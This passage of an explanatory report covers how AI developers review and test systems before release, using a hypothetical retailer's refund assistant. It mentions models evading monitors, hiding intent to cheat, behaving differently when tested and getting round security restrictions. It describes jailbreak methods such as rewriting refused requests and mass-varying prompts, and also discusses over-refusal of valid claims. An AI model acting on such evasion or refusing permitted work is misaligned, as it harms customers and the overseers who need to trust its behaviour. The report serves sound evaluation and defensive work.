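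OpenAI's other steps include filtering personal information and attempted jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) out of users' messages. They also include grading traces, the records of an agent's decisions and tool calls. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends that builders first set a baseline with evals, which are repeatable scored tests. It then advises them to meet their accuracy target with the best models available, and to switch to smaller models only where the results are still acceptable.

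Some of this advice fits the retailer badly. OpenAI says the best way to prevent unwanted refunds is to strengthen the prompt with documented policies and clear examples. But the model may not follow even a longer prompt, so ordinary code that decides which items qualify would protect the retailer better. OpenAI also wants end users to confirm every tool operation, including those that only read data, but Anthropic by default lets Claude Code read files in its starting directory without approval and requires permission for changes. Either rule can protect a user whose own files are at stake. But the retailer's end user is the customer, who will approve his own refund, so the approval has to come from staff.

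IBM's advice, which Thomas sets out in *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, covers an older kind of project, in which an organisation trains a machine-learning model on its own data. The work has five stages: scope and plan, collect and organise, build and test, validate and deploy, and monitor and manage. Early on, the team agrees what fairness and transparency the business expects, and it checks the data for bias before building a model. A separate team or an outside body may then validate the model. After deployment, the operations team watches for drift, and the organisation can retrain or retire the model.

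| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Choose tools, data, permissions and environment | Write down policies with examples, and take care over access | Agree the business purpose and the rules that apply |
| Protect personal data | Control which data sources an agent can use | Remove personal details from inputs | Anonymise regulated data before sharing it |
| Test | Outside testers attack the system | Run evals and grade traces | Test for bias and robustness, then validate |
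| Keep people in control | Approve single actions or a whole plan | Approve every tool operation | Decide what to do when a monitor passes its threshold |
| Resist planted instructions | Train the model, monitor traffic and block attacks | Use fixed fields and input filters | No specific step |
| Retire the system | No specific step | No specific step | Use business or technical criteria |

All three companies advise builders to set limits, protect personal data, test and keep people in control. Their advice differs mainly because an agent can act on planted text, while the models Thomas had in mind mostly produce predictions. He pays more attention to the training data and to keeping builders and validators separate.

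None of the three sets a pass mark. Anthropic writes that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. It adds that companies test their own systems by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

### Microsoft's rewritten standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives a much fuller account of one company's procedures. Microsoft organises these procedures under NIST's four functions and adds a central review before release. Its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, date from 2019 and have now been rewritten by more than 80 employees from over 30 teams.

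The new standard has a Developer Chapter for the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. A separate Deployer Chapter, the first in the standard's history, applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application. The Developer Chapter has core requirements for every product of a given type and scenario requirements for particular cases, such as agents or the most capable models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means identifying the capabilities and uses that need extra assessment. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers conversational products with memory. Teams that build them must limit human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

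The Deployer Chapter is more useful to the retailer. A Microsoft team that wants to deploy an outside application reads the developer's documentation and checks whether the use is restricted or sensitive. A restricted use cannot go ahead, and a sensitive use needs a review. The team records the intended uses and known limitations in an internal registry. It then assesses foreseeable misuse, adds safeguards, and documents the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. The people who supervise the application need training and the ability to override or halt it. The team also writes an incident response plan and, where it can, coordinates with the developer.

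The four deployment examples in the report all concern Microsoft's own products, so none shows the company applying the new chapter to someone else's product. The example closest to the retailer's assistant is Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions about products, prices and licences. It links to its sources and can pass a customer to a human. The team runs automated tests of whether the sources support its answers, and stops deployment if the results fall below a quality bar. Microsoft does not state what the bar is or how often a version has fallen below it.

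### Which products get a closer review

A company with thousands of releases cannot examine them all equally closely. Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system uses the answers to select the relevant requirements. This lets people without specialist knowledge start an assessment, but a wrong answer could mean that a risky product gets a less demanding assessment than it needs. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to check that the assessments fit the products.

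Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review, in which the company's Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. Any of three criteria can trigger it, and each covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use:

- The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when it prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
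- It could restrict or undermine human rights. A camera system in a public space, for instance, could limit freedom of assembly.

A retailer that described its assistant as a tool for refunds of up to $100 would probably conclude that it met none of these criteria. But customers will ask about scorched heaters, and someone may try to get a former partner's address. Both could lead to physical injury, so a more careful description would trigger a review. Microsoft seems to apply the criteria broadly. It reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, because of its "agentic capabilities", which none of the three mentions.

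Microsoft's earlier *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that the system was not designed or evaluated for. For the retailer's system, product-safety advice would be an unsupported use. The report also covers red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Microsoft says that a central team independent of the product groups does the manual red teaming for high-risk products. It says that teams building other products generally test their own, and that reviewers check the results before launch.

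Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in the latest year. More than 30 per cent of the year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for customers. About 21 per cent of the custom systems (roughly 28 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10 per cent (roughly 13 cases) were for financial services.

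Microsoft is less clear about what the larger figure counts. In different passages it describes the nearly 2,500 as cases that teams submitted for guidance, reviews of features or products, and releases it assessed. These counts could differ, because a team could ask for guidance and then abandon the product, or release one product in several stages.

The amount of independent testing is also uncertain. Microsoft's central red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, or about one for every 25 generative AI reviews. The two counts cover periods that overlap only in part, and one operation may have covered several products. Even so, most reviews must have relied on tests by the product teams, automated measurements or outside specialists.

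### The MAI-Image models from training to release

Microsoft used this procedure for MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate pictures from written descriptions. It launched the first in autumn 2025 and the second in spring 2026. In the Map step, the development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. As a first safeguard, they filtered harmful material out of the training data so that the models would be less likely to learn how to depict it.

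The team first tested MAI-Image-1 without external filters to see how much the finished product would depend on them. As expected, some hostile prompts produced harmful images. The team then switched on classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden, to check the user's request and the resulting picture. After a further round with an internal set of hostile prompts, a small group of images needed a closer look. Microsoft describes most of these as mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors in response. When it repeated the exercise on a public benchmarking platform, the improved filters blocked additional images.

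The final review concerned child safety. The team found that the model might draw children when the user had not mentioned any, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. It changed the filter's threshold to reduce how often children appeared, especially in potentially worrying situations. The stricter setting also blocked some harmless pictures, which Microsoft accepted because the risk was serious. This is the clearest decision in the case study, because Microsoft reports the finding, the change and the drawback.

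MAI-Image-2 began with the same safeguards. Reviewers examined more than 2,000 of its images by hand and found a very small number that were potentially harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying with a toy. According to Microsoft, the filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the potentially harmful images showed no pattern. The team rated the model's risk as low and consistent with its predecessor's.

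Two thousand images are too few to rule out rare failures. If reviewers found no seriously harmful image in a random sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that produced a million images a day would generate about 1,500 harmful ones daily. The sample also came from private benchmarking, and the public may make very different requests. Microsoft does not give the number of failures at any stage, so readers cannot tell how much the extra detectors helped or how many harmless images the stricter threshold blocked.

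Microsoft added more safeguards for each product that used the models. Before a public preview on Foundry, its platform for developers, a central evaluation led the team to add classifiers, protections against misuse and stricter filtering of images involving children. In Bing Image Creator, the consumer product, system instructions steer the model towards caution in doubtful cases, and AI image judges scan the finished pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint. Microsoft's account does not give the score that would have stopped a release.

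### Clinicians and product cards

For Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and wearable-device data, Microsoft drew on expertise that its engineers did not have. The team worried that answers might lack credible sources, or be correct in general but wrong for a particular person. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long flight. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions and favour established medical sources. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated its clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety.

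Many clinicians assessed the answers, but Microsoft does not report what share they considered unsafe or how much they agreed. Agreement matters because experts can differ widely on such questions, as they did when rating the safety of mental-health AI. Microsoft released the service to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026.

Microsoft also publishes cards, short documents that describe for customers what a product can do, its limits and how to use it responsibly. It has issued 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026, in addition to those for models. It publishes cards partly because of regulation. For example, it published a model card and a training data summary for MAI-Image-1 under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

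A model card gives a deployer a starting point for its own assessment. If the card lists errors in long conversations, the retailer could transfer customers to staff after a set number of messages. But the card does not cover the retailer's refund tool, so it cannot replace tests of the finished assistant.

### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI develops some of the most capable models, and its staff use them before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the period from training to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three stages. Before a model can move to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. Each review is a release gate, a point that a system may not pass unless it meets stated conditions.

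| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI believes it cannot yet rely on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says the risk changes greatly when its staff start using a model, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

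Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of staff programming work to see how the new model tends to behave. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

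Public release requires more safety evaluations. For its most advanced models, OpenAI repeats its automated attacks and publishes the results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also reviews alerts from staff use to check whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This is a good use of the middle stage, because employees give a model real work that test designers may not have thought of.

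The company makes the final decision itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, this requirement also applies during development. The leaders who judge what is sufficient also answer for the company's commercial results.

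The independence of the reviewers has been disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. In November it began a pilot with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that these organisations will independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

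OpenAI has disclosed several occasions on which safety evidence changed its plans. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff were trying out a model for long tasks in July 2026 when they saw failures that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is evidence that OpenAI was willing to withdraw a model from its own staff, and that the checks before staff use had missed something important.

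In August, OpenAI spent two weeks strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, and paused one type of training on its latest models intended for release while it did so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company's largest planned run of this type remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. In September, an assessment rated a model called Astra Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

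These decisions do not amount to a full safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run of this type. But the company calls complete safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

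### How much the self-reports prove

A count of reviews shows that a company has a procedure and staff to run it. A company that refused 250 of 2,500 proposed releases and one that refused none could both report 2,500 reviews. A low number of refusals would not prove that the reviewers were lenient, since good early advice may lead teams to fix their products or drop bad ideas. To judge a review process, outsiders would need to know how many products it stopped, delayed or changed, and what went wrong later with those it approved.

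Microsoft publishes no such totals for its release reviews. Its case studies describe changes, such as the extra detectors for MAI-Image-1, but the company chose the cases and all of them ended in a release. A case in which reviewers rejected a product would be more informative, even if the product were not named.

Failure rates are missing too. Microsoft reports that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks in tests, but gives neither a rate nor a point of comparison. The same report does include figures for benefits. Developers completed certain coding tasks 55 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, and human resources staff handled 20 per cent more cases with AI help. An internal agent that explains licensing terms answers more than 1,000 questions a week, but Microsoft does not give its error rate. A rate of 1 per cent would mean more than ten wrong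 answers a week, and a rate of 10 per cent would mean more than 100.

OpenAI's disclosures are stronger evidence on this point because they include pauses and missed failures, which a company has little commercial reason to invent. But outsiders cannot tell from a few announced pauses how many models or versions went through the reviews without difficulty, or how many problems OpenAI chose not to publish.

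Microsoft doesn't directly say why it leaves out refused releases and failure rates, although it has explained why such figures could mislead. Its earlier account warns that scientifically valid methods for evaluating generative AI are at an early stage and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real conditions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that nobody can meaningfully assess progress if every organisation measures risk differently. These are good reasons to publish the test method with the result. A company could report, for example, that 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and say who wrote the attacks and which safeguards were switched on. These measurement problems don't affect a count of refused releases.

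Security is a better reason for some omissions. Publishing the exact wording that got past a filter would help attackers, at least until the company fixed the weakness, and customers' custom systems may involve confidential information. But neither concern would normally prevent a company from publishing an overall failure rate or the number of launches it had delayed.

OpenAI investigates any failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and publishes the incident where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, including one their managers might prefer to keep quiet. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree. This internal group also advises on releases.

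## Testing a system before release

The failure rates in the retailer's risk register are estimates, and AI companies publish few rates it could use instead. Testing can replace some of these estimates with measurements. Before any customer sees the assistant, the retailer runs many conversations through it, decides which replies and actions were wrong, and counts them. This works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones, and every count depends on how the retailer grades the results.

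### From risks to test cases

A test case has an input, a set of conditions and an expected result. To test for the double refund in the hazard analysis, the retailer could use a message about a broken lamp as the input and a payment system that takes 40 seconds to respond as the condition. The expected result is exactly one refund. This is the ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome that the retailer checks the output against.

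Staff can write some test cases from the risk register and take others from past conversations, after deleting names and addresses. Past conversations are valuable because real customers misspell product names, ask about two parcels at once and change their story halfway through. But the staff who handled those conversations sometimes made mistakes, so someone should check their decisions before using them as the correct answers.

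| Risk | Test cases | Grading | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | 6,000 messages from past customers | Code compares each refund with the policy | No undeserved refunds |
| Wrong promise of a refund | The same 6,000 conversations | A model judge flags replies and staff read the flagged ones | At most six wrong promises |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Attempts to open someone else's order | Code checks which records the assistant received | The order system blocks every attempt |
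| Dangerous product advice | 200 questions about scorched, leaking or broken goods | Two members of staff read every reply | No reply tells a customer to keep using a dangerous item |
| Refusal of a valid claim | 1,000 valid claims, some of them angry or in two languages | Code compares each decision with the policy | No more wrongful refusals than staff made |

The last row is needed because an assistant that refused every refund would pass the first two tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, also starts from an organisation's own objectives and sets out a four-stage method for turning them into customised tests.

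The retailer should use different cases to improve the assistant and to judge it. If engineers edit the instructions until the assistant passes a set of 500 cases, that result is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union suggest using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The retailer should probably reverse these percentages, which they call a rule of thumb, because it needs thousands of unseen cases to detect rare failures.

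Many organisations have no test set. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75 per cent of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a set of tasks and expected outputs. They relied instead on comparing versions in live use, user feedback and monitoring. These methods can reveal a mistake only after a user has encountered it. In the accompanying survey, only 39 per cent compared the agent with existing software or with people doing the same work.

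### Tests of the model and tests of the application

AI companies often test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that allow comparisons between models. NIST's draft guidance from January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, money or expertise, but accepts that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective. One weakness is that a model's training data may have included a public benchmark's questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a newer NIST scheme that avoids this by using blind test data, initially for models that process images as well as text.

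Benchmark scores can help the retailer choose a supplier, but no public benchmark covers its refund policy or order database. To test the application, the retailer has to run the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and data. Suppose the order database returns the dispatch date when the assistant should receive the delivery date. The assistant could then refuse a refund to a customer whose 30 days have not run out. No test of the model alone would find this fault, because the model reads the date correctly.

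Practical tasks can also be much harder than research benchmarks. *AlphaEval* (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business, and kept the ambiguous instructions and mixed file types of the original work. The best combination of model and agent software averaged 64.41, well below results on research benchmarks. Developers have released stronger models since the study appeared in April, but a newer model's performance still depends on the data and tools each company connects to it.

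The retailer needs a test copy of the application with a dummy payment system, so that test refunds don't pay out real money. The copy should use the same model provider and settings as the released version, because the International Network warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The network also advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the exact version of everything they test. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

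### Grading by rules, people and model judges

Ordinary code is the best way to grade anything the assistant does through a tool. It can check whether a refund went to the right order, and it gives the same result every time. But it cannot easily detect misleading replies. The method for improving customer-service agents in *CARE* (2026) therefore grades each simulated conversation twice. Rules first check whether the agent took the required steps, avoided prohibited actions and made the right change to the records. A separate inspection then examines every decision, because an agent can reach the correct outcome and still break policy in what it writes to the customer.

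People can judge a reply about a scorched heater, but they are slow and they disagree. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how the digital bank Nubank deals with this. Human graders must reach a minimum level of agreement on a question before the bank trusts a model judge with it. One measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

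κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders each mark 5 per cent of conversations as failures, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them by chance. Actual agreement of 94 per cent gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.37. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high. Low agreement often means the question is vague. Graders are more likely to disagree on "Was the reply appropriate?" than on "Did the reply promise a refund that the policy does not allow?"

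Once people agree on the grades, Nubank uses software to rewrite the instructions for a model that acts as a judge until its grades match theirs. The judge can then grade thousands of conversations overnight. Gupta and colleagues list known biases of model judges, such as giving higher grades to longer answers and to text the judge produced.

### Repeated runs

Because the assistant can answer the same message differently each time, the retailer should run important cases more than once. An assistant that handles a case correctly 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row (0.95^5). If the retailer counted the case as passed when at least one run succeeded, the assistant would almost always pass. A customer usually gets one attempt, so the average over all runs is the fairest measure of everyday mistakes. If the assistant leaks an address in any run, the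 whole case should count as failed.

Repeating each question also helps to show whether failures are confined to certain kinds of question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, analyses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on tasks about tables of data and on tasks about logical arguments. But results for the same table question varied less from run to run, and results for different table questions varied more. If the retailer's system repeatedly fails on certain kinds of question, a pattern closer to the table results, the retailer can send those questions to staff. If the system answers the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, a pattern closer to the argument results, the retailer needs a safeguard that covers all questions.

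NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The retailer wants to know the latter, because future customers will not send exactly the messages in its test set. Running 300 messages ten times each produces 3,000 results, but the retailer cannot treat them as 3,000 independent tests because they cover only 300 messages.

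### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the assistant passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

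| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at 10,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 a day |
| 6,000 | 0.05 per cent | 5 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 every 100 days |

The assistant's true failure rate may be far below these bounds, but the tests cannot show that. If the assistant fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the retailer would need roughly 9,500 tests to support a limit of 0.05 per cent.

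Testing for rare, severe harms takes an impractical number of conversations. The live service takes 300 days to handle three million. At five cents each, that many test conversations would cost $150,000, and the retailer would have to repeat the test whenever the AI company changed the model. Design limits, such as restricting the order lookup to the logged-in account, are better because engineers can test that access rule as conventional software.

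The bound also assumes that the test messages resemble a random sample of real ones, so it does not apply to an attacker who tries one wording after another until one works.

### How far to trust a model judge

A judge can flag a good conversation or miss a bad one. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If p is the true failure rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of conversations that the judge flags, q, as:

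q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, and flags 2.9 per cent of the retailer's test conversations. The true failure rate is (0.029 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1 per cent. In 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 290, of which about 92 are real failures and 198 are false alarms. It misses about ten other failures.

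To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the retailer needs a calibration set, a sample of conversations that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and gives a method for dividing the labelling effort between good and bad examples. The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in these estimates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier that looked for similar comments by different reviewers of scientific papers found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, a specificity of 96.8 per cent. If the retailer's judge had that specificity, the same 2.9 per cent of flags would give a corrected failure rate slightly below zero. A difference of 1.2 percentage points in specificity would therefore make all the estimated failures disappear. When failures are rare,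 the retailer would do better to have staff read all 290 flagged conversations, and a random sample of the others to look for missed failures.

Studies show that safety judges both flag safe replies and miss unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human graders on 500 replies from models that process speech. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe replies and missed three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. The judge caught 98 per cent of the unsafe replies and correctly passed 86 per cent of the safe ones. If 1 per cent of a service's replies were unsafe, about 14 of every 15 flags from such a judge would be false alarms.

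Judges can miss far more harmful replies when the writing style changes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a model rewrite replies in different styles without changing how harmful people considered them. With a storytelling style, the share of harmful replies missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points for three judges. Rewriting the same replies as bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy.

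Safety judges do worst on replies to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the replies harmful, or 22 per cent (the paper swaps its two percentages). But the sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the four judges would probably do better on everything the models wrote. The study shows that a judge's flags can be unreliable under attack, but it doesn't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

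Giving an LLM judge a clearer definition of harm does not always improve its judgements. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges tested in five languages largely applied their default standard of safety even when the instructions gave a different one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The retailer should therefore expect a judge to miss some dangerous replies to questions about damaged heaters, because such replies can sound polite and helpful.

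Comparing two systems is harder still, because the judge may grade one more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers but clearly better on Qwen's, and its grades understated Gemma's accuracy and overstated Qwen's. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, because the correction divided it by about 0.38, the formula's denominator for Qwen's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. When the retailer compares an old version of the assistant with a new one, people should therefore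 label a sample of answers from each.

### Red teaming

A random sample of customers' messages contains few attacks, so the retailer also needs people who try to make the assistant fail, which is called red teaming. It begins with a scope that sets out what the testers may attack, which tools and accounts they may use, how long they have and what counts as success. The retailer might give four people a week to obtain a refund that policy forbids, access another customer's order or get dangerous advice about a product. They would work on the test copy with invented customers.

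The testers should not be the people who built the assistant. To test an assistant for people who care for older relatives, the research organisation NORC used five of its staff from outside the project team. They included health researchers, data scientists and non-technical staff who acted as ordinary users. A small firm could do the same with people from its warehouse and finance department.

Manual testing can find failures that nobody had predicted, but its coverage is uneven. Faculty, a company with its own automated system, points out in *Beyond manual red teaming* that testers can follow only a few conversations in depth and that two experts who start from the same question may soon diverge. This makes it hard to compare versions of a system. Automated attacks are easier to repeat. In one type, a model reads the assistant's refusal, rewrites the request and tries again. In another,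 a program sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of the same request. Both types tend to rely on a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and such judges have their own weaknesses under attack. There is no settled procedure for combining manual and automated testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many questions about how to conduct red teaming remained open even after Microsoft's team had examined 100 products.

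The retailer then grades each problem found by the harm it could cause and how easily someone could repeat it. Access to a stranger's address is critical even if it took a specialist two days. An undeserved $20 refund is minor if the attack worked once in 50 attempts, but serious if one sentence produces the refund every time, because someone could post that sentence on a forum. The tester should therefore repeat each successful attack, perhaps 20 times, before anyone assigns a grade.

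Engineers turn a discovered failure into a permanent test by saving the whole conversation, the order record and the software versions, and writing down what the assistant should have done. They also need variants with other products, wordings and languages, because a filter that blocks one exact sentence will pass the original test but fail when a customer rephrases it. The retailer can give some variants to the engineers and keep others hidden for the final test.

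#### Comparing attack success rates

Suppliers may quote an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why two such rates often cannot be compared. It examines an earlier study that reported rates of 89 per cent for one method of attack and 31 per cent for another. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the second used a single response. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

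Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of a set of unaltered harmful requests 50 times to an older model, Llama 2, using a highly random sampling setting. They obtained at least one harmful reply for 83 per cent of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on the same model, although that study used a different judge. Much of the sophisticated attacks' apparent success may therefore have come from repetition.

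A judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76 per cent of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failed ones, while the corresponding figures for the second system are 90 and 30 per cent.

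The test requests may also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that one published set labels as forbidden, and considered only one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy. Before the retailer chooses a supplier with an attack success rate of 3 per cent over one with 10 per cent, it should ask how many attempts each attack had, what the attackers requested and how accurately the judge graded each system.

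### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried combining scripted tests, red teaming and trials with ordinary users in one evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, and plan a trip.

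NIST (2025) calls the three parts testing levels. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed list of prompts through the application. Despite the name, this is a scripted test of an application in this report's terms. The meal planner had eight prompts, including requests for a barbecue menu for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make each application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a realistic purpose and then filled in a questionnaire. An application could break a rule by revealing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

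*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues. The paper analyses three application-task pairs, using 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

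| Testing level | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

In tests with scripted prompts, the trip planner looked safer than it did at the other levels of testing, and the meal planner looked much worse. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores: users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with automated single prompts, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. In the field tests, the meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on annotators' labels, which fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

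The pilot supports using more than one kind of test, but its figures are too uncertain to rank products. The samples were small, the scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing the columns because each combines a different application with a different task. Grading was also difficult, and in 111 of 964 initial risk annotations the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken a rule.

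### Release gates and regression tests

The conditions in the retailer's table become a release gate when somebody has the authority to stop the launch if the assistant misses one of them. The retailer should set these conditions before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that finds nine wrong promises may decide afterwards that nine is acceptable. The retailer should also decide in advance what happens after a failure. If engineers fix the fault and run the same 6,000 cases again, a clean result is weaker evidence because they now know which case failed. Testing on a new sample of 6,000 cases would avoid this problem.

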